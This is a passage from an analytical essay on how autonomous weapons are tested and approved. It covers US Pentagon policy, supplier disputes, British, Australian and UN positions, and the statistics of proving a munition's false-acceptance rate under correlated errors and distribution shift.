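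As written, the directive reflects the weak version of the claim, in which testing supports a judgment that people still make. But the last human judgment may be the decision to launch. If the officials approve a weapon, the directive permits it to select and attack a vehicle that no person has seen, which is what the strong version recommends.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense may waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". According to the Congressional Research Service, a law passed for the 2026 budget year requires the Pentagon to tell Congress about any such waiver, and an earlier law requires an annual report through 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

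### Fewer testers and a new directive

Testing depends on people with the time and authority to say no. Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 because it did not trust the services to evaluate their own weapons. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its earlier size, and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office duplicated work done elsewhere and that the cut would save more than $300 million a year.

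Under the directive, the office oversees standards for realistic tests of autonomous weapons, evaluates whether the weapons under its oversight have met them, approves the test plans for major programmes, and sets standards for collecting data after fielding. It was the closest thing the Pentagon had to an independent regulator, and the cut came just as more autonomous weapons were on their way to it. The services keep their own test organisations, and a smaller headquarters doesn't prove that anyone has tested a particular weapon badly.

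On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered a revision of the directive. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave Hegseth 90 days, until 3 September, to complete it and called for a review every year after that. No revised directive appears to have become public by early November. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees in Congress within 30 days of changing the text and explain why it did so.

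The order calls for AI that is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and for rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It goes further than the 2023 directive in defining robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions", whereas the directive calls for good performance in realistic ones. Testers can try some conditions outside the intended ones, but not those nobody has thought of. The order also holds commanders responsible for the legal use of AI and requires AI systems to respect the chain of command. It leaves open whether the revised directive should keep the phrase about appropriate human judgment.

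Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned the Pentagon about the revision that month, asking how the department was balancing rapid adoption against the risk that enemies might manipulate an autonomous weapon to make it hit friendly troops or civilians. Test teams usually play a less malicious enemy, such as one who hides a radar to save it. An enemy who lures a munition onto a school bus may be trying to get American forces expelled from the host country.

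NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, says the Pentagon approved a new version of its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing it. The doctrine envisages a shift from people starting each action to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and it suggests that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems. It calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines but does not supply them. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Both can be true, since the doctrine's chapter is about the future and the official was describing the present. The doctrine does not approve any weapon, but it suggests that officials will be asked to approve systems that initiate actions themselves.

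### Approval as a source of delay

Hegseth's counter-drone memo of 28 September 2026 requires approving authorities to treat delays as operational risks, Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*. The memo covers systems for bringing down unauthorised drones, mainly around American bases and infrastructure, but not munitions like the radar hunter.

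According to ExecutiveGov, legal reviews of counter-drone weapons should take no more than ten days once the lawyers have the information they need. Approvers will give interim or conditional approval when testing indicates low or manageable risk, so that troops can use a system while others finish the paperwork. Anyone who turns down a request must sign an explanation. A service may not repeat another's safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk. It must also use test results that another part of the government has already accepted, so that commanders who face the same threat get approval faster.

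Much of this is reasonable, since a second review of an identical system may find nothing new, and a base without a working defence is also in danger while it waits for legal review. The weak point is the reuse of test results, because two commanders may face the same model of drone in very different places. A jammer or an interceptor that did well over an empty range in Arizona may behave differently beside a civilian airport, even against the same drone. Whether reviewers treat the airport as a different use will probably matter more than the ten-day limit.

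Hegseth issued a corrected copy of the memo dated 5 November. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the main change is to the route legal reviews take. Completed reviews still go to the Pentagon's General Counsel, but now through the legal adviser of Joint Interagency Task Force 401, which leads the counter-drone effort, instead of a deputy general counsel. The corrected copy also drops a line that had given that deputy a part in coordinating a fielding review. The Pentagon did not immediately explain the change, which puts the paperwork in the hands of an office whose spokesman has said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy".

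### What the auditors found

Before a weapon is fielded, the senior officials must also verify that its use of AI fits the Pentagon's Responsible AI strategy, a 2022 plan for building trustworthy AI. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), reviewed the plan's progress. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, gives the Pentagon's count of 378 uses of AI across the department and notes that the plan contains 64 lines of effort. In April 2026, 29 of these were still incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The division that supports the plan had filled three of its ten posts, and the council meant to resolve problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025.

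GAO also surveyed officials on ten AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (KJZZ, 2026), an NPR report on the audit, states that six of the ten projects had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Officials on four said their requirements did not follow the department's responsible-AI tenets, and officials on three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system after deployment.

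The survey covered only ten of 378 projects, so it can't show how common these gaps are among autonomous weapons. Several of the ten were at an early stage, and most had taken at least first steps to follow the tenets. But the directive requires a monitoring regime before fielding, and a project whose own staff don't know whether one will exist still has work to do before it can be fielded. Hegseth said in January that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment".

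### Two suppliers and the question of reliability

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, fell out with the Pentagon early in 2026 over two uses that its terms prohibited: mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In a public statement that February, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical to national defence, but that current leading models were not reliable enough to run them. He said that the company had offered to work with the Pentagon to improve their reliability, and that the Pentagon had not accepted.

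The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's models for all lawful purposes. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said that it had no interest in using AI for autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. The two sides were thus not far apart on what the Pentagon should do that year, but they disagreed over whether the company that built a model or the department that uses it should decide when it is good enough. The Next Web's *Trump signs memo putting ‘most advanced AI’ into military hands* reports that the government blacklisted Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the company refused.

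OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon at about the same time and published some of the terms. One clause cites the 2023 directive and requires rigorous verification, validation and testing of AI in autonomous and semi-autonomous systems before deployment. Another bars the Pentagon from using the model to direct autonomous weapons independently wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human *control*. But the directive requires human *judgment*, which need not mean manual control. Read literally, the second clause may therefore forbid very little, leaving the testing requirement as the main restriction. OpenAI has answered that the contract refers to the rules as they stood when the parties signed it, so weakening the directive later would not loosen the contract. It also says that its models run in the cloud under this contract, so they could not power a weapon in the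 field.

NSPM-11 has since limited what suppliers can do. The government must ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or materially change an AI system on which American forces depend without the government's knowledge and approval. The rule is meant to prevent a company's decision from stopping a commander's equipment in the middle of a battle. In civil aviation, though, the manufacturer is often the first to learn of a fault, and Airbus could tell the world's airlines to change the A320's software over a weekend. A company that found a dangerous error in a weapon's model could still warn the Pentagon, but it would need the government's approval to withdraw the model.

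### Britain and Australia

British policy since 2022 has opposed weapons that select and attack targets without "meaningful and context-appropriate human involvement" over their lifetime. This differs little in practice from the American policy, despite the stricter-sounding wording, because the British government accepts that involvement can mean setting a system's limits in advance, without supervising it in real time. The detailed rules are in JSP 936, a directive on dependable AI that the Ministry of Defence published in November 2024. It covers a system's whole life, from planning and testing to retirement, and puts named senior officers in charge of responsible AI in each part of the ministry. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), those officers' joint account of their work, also describes an ethics panel of outside and inside experts that has advised the ministry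 since 2021.

The British rules cover every kind of AI, from weapons to office software. The American Directive 3000.09 covers only weapons and names the three people who must sign, which makes it clearer who approved a weapon. The British rules give outside critics a standing place to object, through a panel that only advises.

Australia has gone furthest in describing testing as a form of control. Its 2019 paper for the UN talks set out a "system of control" that covers a weapon's design, testing, legal review and acceptance, then training, the rules for a particular operation and the weapon's use, and finally a review after the attack. No single stage has to provide all the control. This is a good description of how armed forces control any weapon, but one stage can make up for another only if it can catch the other's mistakes. In a wide search by the radar-hunting munition, no stage before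 the dive could detect the bus.

### The argument at the United Nations

Australia's paper is part of a long dispute among the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. A formal group of government experts has worked on autonomous weapons since 2017. It decides by consensus, which favors wording that each party can interpret in its own way. In 2019 the group agreed on eleven guiding principles, including that interaction between humans and machines may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. States that consider testing enough and states that want a person watching each attack could both accept that principle.

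The United States and Israel have most clearly counted the early stages as part of human judgment. In a 2018 paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the American government called "appropriate" a "flexible term" and said that no fixed level of human judgment applies to every context. Israel argued in the talks that people exercise judgment when they design, test and approve a weapon as well as when they decide to use it. This argument has some merit, since a committee with a year, test results and a lawyer may well judge better than a frightened operator with 12 seconds. But the committee judges radar vehicles in general, without knowing which one the weapon will attack or on what road.

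The International Committee of the Red Cross has pressed that difficulty hardest. Since 2021 it has called for a ban on autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can adequately predict, and on those that target people. It wants all other autonomous weapons to be limited in their targets, duration, area and scale, used only where civilians are absent, and supervised by humans who can intervene. Some of these limits resemble those in the American Directive 3000.09, but the directive ties time and area to the commander's intentions, while the Red Cross wants them tight enough for a commander to judge the specific attack. The 100-square-kilometre search for unlocated radars would therefore be hard to defend under its proposal, however well the munition had done in its tests.

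Many states in Latin America, Africa and Europe want a binding treaty along similar lines. Russia holds that existing law is enough. China has proposed banning only weapons that meet several conditions, including that nobody could switch them off and that they would learn beyond what people expected. Few armies would want to buy such weapons. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. In late 2025 the United States joined the states opposing a further resolution.

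In their 2025 working drafts, the experts called for context-appropriate human judgment and control over the weapon's use, and listed testing and legal review as additional measures, not as a replacement. In November 2026 the treaty's parties decided to draw up an instrument by 2028. The forum works by consensus, so the wording will have to be acceptable both to governments that count a test report as human judgment and to those that do not.

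## What a test result can show about a weapon's error rate

Neither the American directive nor the UN drafts set a maximum error rate for autonomous weapons. Suppose the officials who approve the radar-hunting munition set one, and require the munition to accept no more than 1 civilian truck in 1,000 as a target. The testers then have to decide how many trucks to show it, and the officials have to work out what a good result implies for a search over a real road.

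### How many trucks the testers need

Let p be the munition's false-acceptance rate. Its chance of correctly rejecting one truck is 1 − p. If the trials are independent, so that an error on one truck makes an error on the next neither more nor less likely, its chance of rejecting n trucks in a row is (1 − p)^n. As in the calculation for airliners, a system exactly at the limit should have only a 5% chance of passing. The testers therefore set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

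n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

When p is 0.001, n is 2,995 trucks. For small p, n is roughly 3/p, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p.

If the munition rejects all 2,995 trucks, the testers can claim "at 95% confidence" that its error rate is at most 1 in 1,000. This means a munition with a worse rate would pass such a test less than one time in 20. It does not mean this munition has a 95% chance of being good enough, because that chance also depends on how likely it was to be good enough before the test.

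If the munition wrongly accepts one truck during the test, the testers need more trucks to show with 95% confidence that its error rate is below 1 in 1,000. The chance of at most one error in n trials is (1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1), where p is the error rate. Setting this equal to 0.05 with p = 0.001 gives about 4,740 trucks. The munition's tested rate of 1 in 1,000 is therefore less reassuring if it comes from a short test. If it wrongly accepted one of 1,000 trucks, the testers could rule out only error rates above about 1 in 210 at the same confidence.

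The test with no errors allowed can also fail good weapons. A munition with a true error rate of 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the rate the officials allow, would have a 26% chance of making at least one error in 2,995 trials. Testers can fail fewer good weapons by running a longer test that allows a few errors, if they can get enough trucks for the extra trials.

Kalra and Paddock made the same calculation for self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the American research organisation RAND. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20%, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would take 8.8 billion miles,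 or about 400 years with the same fleet. By comparison, a 2026 study described in The Drive's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Crash Less Often Than Human Drivers* covered about 50 million driverless miles.

Those figures are so large because deaths are rare. Reported injuries are about 70 times as common, and Kalra and Paddock find that a few million miles without one could demonstrate an acceptable injury rate. A limit of 1 truck in 1,000 is even easier to test, and far easier than the billion hours that airliner designers face. Defenders of tested weapons can fairly say that a meaningful test of their munition is possible, but it is possible only because the limit is loose. A limit of 1 truck in a million would require a test with about 3 million trucks.

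### How many trials weapons get

Weapon programmes test-fire far fewer than 3,000 weapons. StormBreaker is a 250-pound American glide bomb with a radar seeker that can follow a moving vehicle in bad weather. According to *Small Diameter Bomb (SDB) II*, a report by the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, the Air Force released 59 of the bombs from F-15E fighters in tests that ended in 2019, and authorised the bomb for use on that aircraft in September 2020. In 43 of the releases the bomb used the mode meant mainly for moving targets, and in the other 16 it flew to coordinates or a laser spot.

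DOT&E judged these tests adequate for evaluating the bomb's effectiveness. That seems reasonable, since people choose StormBreaker's targets and the testers mostly wanted to know whether it would hit them. But even if all 59 releases had been independent trials with a civilian truck in view, and the bomb had rejected every truck, the result would support only a false-acceptance rate of at most 5%.

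There is less test data on the AARGM-ER, the American missile most like the radar-hunting munition. It homes in on an enemy radar's signals, then switches on its own radar so that it can still find the target if the enemy crew shuts theirs down. DOT&E's *Advanced Anti-Radiation Guided Missile* reports that the Navy fired three in the 2025 budget year and only one test succeeded. DOT&E found the data insufficient even for a preliminary assessment of the missile. The Navy still planned to declare it operational in the last quarter of 2026, before the formal operational tests begin.

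Engineers can test a weapon's recognition without firing it. They can carry the seeker under an aircraft, fly it past vehicles and record which ones it would have attacked. These captive-carry flights cost much less than a missile, and DOT&E has advised the Navy in three successive annual reports to make more of them. A few weeks of flying could perhaps test the radar-hunting munition's seeker on trucks 3,000 times.

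The 3,000 trials may not be independent. If the range has 20 trucks and the seeker passes each one 150 times, the testers will have 3,000 results, but a truck that the munition rejects on the first pass will probably be rejected on the next. In the worst case, each truck always produces the same answer, and the testers have run only 20 trials. Twenty correct rejections support only the claim that the error rate is at most 14%. The upper limit that the test supports is therefore somewhere between 1 in 1,000 and 14%, and the number of passes alone is not enough to determine where.

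Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, treat this dependence as a second unknown. Their model includes both the chance that any run of a program fails and the chance that a run fails when the previous one has failed. The two are equal if runs are independent. An assessor who doubts that they are equal has to include that uncertainty in the calculation. For the munition, the simplest remedy is to test it on more trucks, varying their make, load, paint, angle and surroundings as much as possible.

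### Starting with some confidence

So far the calculation has left out what the testers knew before the first trial. They may have seen an earlier version of the munition perform well, or have good reason to trust the engineers. Bayesian inference lets them use this knowledge. They start with a prior, a set of probabilities for the munition's possible error rates, and each result shifts probability towards the rates that make that result more likely.

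Hardly anyone can write down a complete prior that reflects what they believe. An official might be willing to say she is 90% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, but not how the remaining 10% divides among 1 in 5,000, 1 in 500 and 1 in 50. A standard curve would fill in the gaps, and its exact shape would hardly matter with a lot of data. But the shape matters a great deal when tests produce few failures or none, and *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that such extra assumptions "risk dangerously unsound reasoning".

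Conservative Bayesian inference avoids the extra assumptions by having the assessor state only the beliefs she is prepared to defend. It then uses whichever prior consistent with those beliefs gives the least favourable conclusion.

For the munition, that prior is easy to find. The official's 90% goes on a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, the worst rate that her statement allows for a good munition. The other 10% goes just above 1 in 1,000, because a munition that is only slightly too bad is the hardest to catch. After n trucks without an error, her confidence that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000 is

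0.9 × 0.9999^n / (0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.1 × 0.999^n)

An official who starts with 90% confidence reaches 95% after about 830 trucks, far fewer than the 2,995 needed under the ordinary rule. One who starts with 50% needs about 3,270, slightly more than 2,995, and one who starts with 95% needs none. The official's 95% is a degree of belief about this particular munition, unlike the 95% in the ordinary rule.

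The saving is legitimate if her initial 90% rests on evidence that others can examine. Like the ordinary rule, it also requires the new trials to be independent and to resemble the weapon's real use. Most of the early work assumed tests with no failures, which suits a nuclear plant's shutdown system better than a machine that recognises vehicles. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) extends the method to tests with some failures, since AI systems do fail in operation.

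Researchers have since extended it in other ways, according to the review in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026). Some use it to plan a gradual deployment, in which each period of safe operation justifies the next. Others carry evidence from before a software change over to the changed system, assuming the change was an improvement. That assumption would be risky if engineers retrained the munition to recognise radars on commercial trucks, because its old record of rejecting such trucks could then be misleading. The munition's classifier gives a yes-or-no answer, and the review describes the work on classifiers of that kind as preliminary.

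### What simulation adds

A simulator can present the munition with more trucks in a night than a test range could in a year, and in settings that no range has, such as a crowded market with three kinds of jammer operating at once. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) says live testing across all combat scenarios is "simply not feasible" and treats simulation as a necessary part of the evidence.

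Tests on simulated trucks measure a munition's error rate only on simulated trucks. Suppose the simulator leaves out the ladders, tarpaulins and loose cables that real trucks carry on their roofs. The munition might wrongly accept 1 in 10,000 simulated trucks as targets, but 1 in 500 real trucks. Ten million simulated runs would estimate the first rate very precisely, and officials who mistook it for the second would be wrong by a factor of 20. Someone therefore has to validate the simulator against the real world, for the munition's particular seeker and the conditions in question.

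Engineers can learn more about whether a simulator matches reality by comparing recognition scores than by counting errors, which are so rare that counting them would take thousands of real trucks. Recognition software typically gives each object a score and accepts it above some threshold, so engineers can photograph a few hundred real trucks, model the same trucks in the simulator and see whether the scores agree. Every truck then provides information, including those the munition correctly rejects. However, the wrong acceptances come from the few trucks with unusually high scores, and a few hundred photographs provide the least data about those.

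The US Navy's Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), which flies to a starting point and uses its own sensors to locate and identify a ship, shows how much can depend on validating a simulation. In the 2024 budget year, the Navy fired four of the 1.1 version in one salvo at a moving target and another one later, having already fielded that version in November 2023. DOT&E's *Offensive Anti-Surface Warfare (OASuW) Increment 1* reports that the live shots up to then had taken place in benign conditions. The missile hit its target in those tests, but the Navy had tested it in more realistic conditions only in simulation and had not finished validating the simulator. DOT&E asked for live tests with more realistic threats, partly to provide data for checking the simulation.

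Missile defence has the same problem after two decades of large budgets. According to DOT&E's *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, enemies have been developing new missiles faster than testers can build targets and computer models to represent them, and the American air-defence system Patriot still had no independently accredited model. A simulator for the munition would also have to represent badly parked vehicles, hidden radars and the many different loads that trucks carry.

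Simulation is more dependable for finding faults than for proving that they are rare. If the simulated munition attacks a cement mixer, engineers can test the real munition against a real cement mixer on the range to see whether it makes the same error. They have no similar way to confirm a simulation in which the munition never does anything wrong.

### The same error rate with more trucks

Even if the munition's true rates match the 95% and 1 in 1,000 from its tests, its chance of hitting a truck depends on how many trucks it encounters.

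A weapon that wrongly accepts one truck in 1,000 will make an average of 0.2 wrong acceptances when it inspects 200 trucks. If the errors are independent, the probability of at least one is about 1 − e^(−0.2), or 18%. With 2,000 trucks, the average rises to 2 and the probability of at least one wrong acceptance to about 86%.

If a single radar vehicle is among the trucks, the munition accepts it 95% of the time. Among 200 trucks, it therefore accepts on average 0.95 real targets and 0.2 trucks, so real targets make up 0.95/1.15, or about 83%, of the objects it accepts. Among 2,000 trucks, they make up 0.95/2.95, or about 32%. The munition's tested rates are the same in both places, but in the busier one most of the objects it accepts are trucks.

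The *base rate*, which is how common real targets are among all the objects the weapon meets, has changed. The same problem arises in screening for rare diseases, where most positive results can belong to healthy people even when the test is fairly accurate. A doctor can order a second test before operating, but the munition makes no second check before it attacks unless its designers build one in.

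The officials could sensibly put the base rate into the certificate, for example by approving the munition only for areas with fewer than 200 trucks. The commander could also shrink the search area. If trucks are spread evenly, searching 10 square kilometres instead of 100 reduces the number of trucks from 200 to 20 and the chance of a wrong acceptance to about 2%. But somebody then has to know how many trucks are on the roads that afternoon, and a count from last week will be badly wrong if today is market day.

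### A munition that can attack only once

The 83% and 32% describe everything the munition would accept if it kept searching. A real munition destroys itself in its first attack, so the order in which it encounters objects also matters. US Air Force researchers worked on this problem around 2000, when several laboratories were developing munitions to search wide areas for vehicles on their own.

In *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, Jacques (2002) builds his model around the *false target attack rate*, α. This is the number of objects per square kilometre that the recognition software could mistake for targets, multiplied by the chance that the munition attacks each one it meets. If there are 200 trucks in 100 square kilometres and the munition has a 1 in 1,000 chance of attacking each one it meets, α is 2 × 0.001, or 0.002 per square kilometre.

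If the false targets are scattered at random, the munition has a chance of e^(−αA) of searching an area A without attacking one of them. A target that it would reach early in the search is therefore safer from being missed in this way than one that it would reach late. Averaging over all the places where a single target might be, Jacques finds that the chance of getting to it before wasting the munition on something else is

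(1 − e^(−αA)) / (αA)

Multiplying this by 95% gives the chance that the munition attacks the radar vehicle. The table applies the model to the invented munition as it searches the whole square, which is certain to contain one radar vehicle. The table also includes a stricter setting, in which the engineers have raised the recognition threshold so that the munition accepts only 80% of radar vehicles but only 1 truck in 10,000.

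| Setting | Trucks in the square | Attacks the radar vehicle | Attacks a truck | Attacks nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 200 | 86% | 10% | 4% |
| Standard | 2,000 | 41% | 58% | 1% |
| Strict | 200 | 79% | 1% | 20% |
| Strict | 2,000 | 73% | 11% | 16% |

With 2,000 trucks, the strict setting is better for both the commander and the truck drivers. It misses more of the radar vehicles it meets, but it meets them much more often because it has not already dived on a truck. With 200 trucks, their interests conflict. The standard setting destroys the radar more often, 86% of the time against 79%, but it also hits a truck about eight times as often. A designer who maximised the chance of destroying the radar would calculate correctly and choose the standard setting. The strict setting also needs more testing to certify, since it takes about 30,000 trucks without an error to support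 an error rate of 1 in 10,000.

In later work, the munition can adjust its threshold as it flies. Rosario's 2007 thesis, *Optimal Sensor Threshold Control and the Weapon Operating Characteristic*, calculates the schedule of thresholds that gives the best chance of attacking the target during the search. In his model, the density of false targets comes from battlefield intelligence, and no test of the seeker can supply it.

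Jacques likewise says that captive-carry flights can measure how often the munition accepts each kind of object as a target, but that the analyst has to change the density of objects to suit the terrain. Looking for a Scud missile launcher in a desert produces far fewer false attacks than looking for a command van around a motorway junction. He reports that earlier analyses found the false target attack rate to be the most critical single factor in whether these munitions succeed. In his example of a 50-square-kilometre search for one target, the chance of success starts to fall quickly once the rate passes 0.01 per square kilometre, which is half the rate of the standard munition among 2,000 trucks.

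These models mostly treat a false attack as a wasted munition, though Jacques notes that an analyst can include civilian vehicles as a separate category and estimate the expected damage to them. The mathematics is the same either way, but an air force that counts only wasted munitions may accept a false-attack rate that it would reject if it also counted harm to the drivers.

### When every copy makes the same mistake

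A second munition could check the first one's identification, as a doctor's second test checks the result of the first. In one of Jacques's simulations, two munitions follow the same path, and neither attacks unless both recognise the object as a target. If their errors are independent, the false-acceptance rate falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million, and the chance of recognising a real target falls from 95% to about 90%.

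Jacques finds that the rule usually helps but sometimes hurts. With a lethal warhead and a false target attack rate of 0.05 per square kilometre, it raises the chance of destroying the target from about 20% to 49%. At a rate of 0.005, the chance falls slightly, from 72% to 70%, because there are few false attacks to prevent and the second opinion sometimes vetoes a correct attack.

These figures assume that the munitions' errors are independent, which Jacques himself says is not strictly valid. Whatever made the first munition mistake a truck for a target is still there when the second arrives. In his example, a munition wrongly accepts three kinds of non-target 5%, 10% and 20% of the time, and they are mixed so that the average is 10%. If one munition has wrongly accepted an object, that object is more likely to be of the most confusing kind, and the chance that a second munition also accepts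 it rises to 14.5%. He recommends sending the second munition in from a different direction so that it sees another side of the truck.

His example is a mild case, because the two munitions' decisions are still independent for a given kind of object. Two copies of the same software share their faults, as two flight computers running one program do. If the first munition accepts a truck as a target because of the shape of a ladder on its roof, the second will probably accept it too, so its confirmation adds very little.

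The same thing can happen across a whole fleet. Suppose the munition wrongly accepts 1 truck in 100 when there is snow on their roofs and none otherwise, and that snow lies on one day in ten. Its average error rate over the year is 1 in 1,000, as before. If an army launches 100 munitions on a single day, and each passes 200 trucks and no radar vehicles, independent errors would lead about 18 of the munitions to hit a truck, whatever the weather. With the snow fault, about 87 would hit a truck on a snowy day and none would on any other day.

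Over the year, the munition with the snow fault hits fewer trucks, because its errors fall on the same flights and each munition can attack only once. But a commander who has seen it work for nine days has no warning that it will fail on the tenth. Testers face a similar problem. If they show the munition 3,000 trucks during one dry week, it will reject all of them, and the formula will give 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1 in 1,000, even though the test covered only one kind of weather.

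Human soldiers also make mistakes together, as when a whole unit receives the wrong description of an enemy vehicle. But they differ in eyesight, experience and caution, so one may hesitate where the rest would fire. A fleet with identical software lacks that variety. An army could restore some of it by buying munitions from two manufacturers and requiring both types to agree, but if both companies trained their networks on the same images, both types might still misidentify the same object, such as a ladder.

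## Why performance changes outside the test conditions

The munition with the snow fault would pass its tests if nobody ran them in snow. Engineers use the term *distribution shift* when a system operates in conditions that differ from those in which it was trained or tested. More testing in dry weather would not reveal the fault.

Not every change in conditions reduces performance. A munition trained on pictures from June may work just as well in September. Measurement is needed to find out, and researchers have measured the effects of such changes in some detail for recognizing vehicles in radar images, a task similar to the munition's.

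### Ten vehicles in a field

Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) builds a picture of the ground from echoes that an aircraft collects as it flies, and it works at night and through cloud. Since the late 1990s, researchers who want computers to recognise vehicles in such pictures have mostly used MSTAR, a set of images of ten military vehicles that the US Air Force's research laboratory and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, made public.

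In the standard test, a network learns from pictures taken at a depression angle (how steeply the radar looks down) of 17°, then has to name the vehicles in pictures taken at 15°. Good networks have scored about 99% for years, but the test is very easy. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) lists the vehicles' serial numbers in its protocol, and both sets of pictures show the same ten vehicles. A network that scores 99% can therefore recognise the same individual vehicles, such as one particular T-72 tank, from an angle two degrees lower.

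Extended tests use larger changes of angle, or different T-72 tanks. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* describes experiments in which some of the training pictures were deliberately mislabelled. Accuracy tended to fall as the difference in angle grew. With 30% of the labels wrong, an ordinary network recognised different T-72s and BMP-2s (infantry fighting vehicles) 58% of the time. In the standard test, it scored 78% even with 40% of the labels wrong.

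Even the 99% is a doubtful measure of how well networks recognize vehicles. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the vehicle in the middle of every MSTAR picture, leaving only a narrow frame of ground. A modern network trained on these frames still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, against 10% by guessing, so the ground around each vehicle was evidently distinctive enough to identify it. Networks given only the vehicle scored 98.5%, which shows that they don't need the ground, but the usual test score doesn't show whether a network relies on the ground or the vehicle. Researchers had warned about the shared backgrounds in 2004 and 2005, but MSTAR remained the main benchmark.

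### Forty vehicles in five places

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), from China's National University of Defense Technology, built *ATRNet-STAR* as a harder replacement for the MSTAR dataset. They used radar on a drone to image 40 types of civilian vehicle in a city, a factory, woodland, sandstone country and bare soil, at four depression angles. They then tested ten networks, first under conditions similar to those in training and then with one condition changed. The table gives the highest score in each test, compared with the 2.5% expected from guessing.

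| Change between training and testing | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| None: the same mix of places, angles and radar settings | 96.4% |
| A different radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| A different polarisation (the orientation of the radar waves) | 84.6% |
| From a depression angle of 15° to 30°, 45° and 60° | 43.1% |
| From open ground to the city, factory and woodland | 33.6% |
| From one sixth of the directions around the vehicle to the rest | 29.0% |

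Changing the radar's settings reduced performance only a little, but changing the place or the viewpoint reduced it severely. The 96.4% figure is probably somewhat too high, because the team divided the pictures at random, so near-identical pictures of one vehicle could end up in both the training and test sets.

Shaya repeated the change of location with a network of the same design as one of the ten. It scored 96.8% on new pictures from the open ground where it had trained and 22.8% on pictures from the new locations. When Shaya blanked out the surroundings and retrained the network, its accuracy in the new locations rose to 30.8%. The background had lowered accuracy there because the network had learned associations between ground and vehicle that no longer held.

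Training on more radar images did not fix this. Shaya also tested a network pretrained on about 180,000 SAR images, and it scored 16.8% in the new places. With the vehicle removed from the standard test images, it scored 4 to 6 points higher than the ordinary network, so it relied on the ground even more. Perhaps the pretraining had mainly taught it to recognise terrain, though Shaya has not tested this explanation.

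In another experiment, Shaya trained every network on the same number of pictures and varied the angles at which the radar had taken them. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° from the test angle, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. Spreading the pictures over more angles did not help, because each angle then had fewer pictures. A much larger collection might improve accuracy.

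These figures measure how well the networks identified which of 40 vehicles they were looking at, so they are not false-acceptance rates. A network lost a point for confusing two family cars, but the same mistake by the munition would do no harm as long as it attacked neither. The networks also could not answer "none of these", as a weapon should be able to. Shaya's paper is a preprint by one researcher, although its results after the change of place fall within the range that Liu and colleagues found. A munition certified with a nearly perfect score in one kind of place could still score very badly a few kilometres away, and officials could not tell this from the first score.

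### Wrong answers given with confidence

Designers can let the munition attack only when its recognition score is high, as in the strict setting discussed earlier. This protects truck drivers only if unfamiliar scenes produce low scores.

In 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described an experimental targeting program that performed poorly after its testers changed the sensor. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, an article in the defence publication Defense One, the program first received data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile from an oblique angle. The testers then switched to a sensor that looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time" but assigned its answers 90% confidence.

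If a program's confidence is accurate, about nine in ten of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right. A rule that accepted only answers with at least 80% confidence could have accepted most of this program's mistakes. Simpson blamed the training data rather than the algorithm. Since the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, it is hard to say which change worsened the program's performance.

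This is weak evidence because it rests on a general's rounded figures about an experimental program that is now at least five years old. Simpson was describing a test, but Military Times has since reported the result as achieved "in real conditions", which makes it sound like combat.

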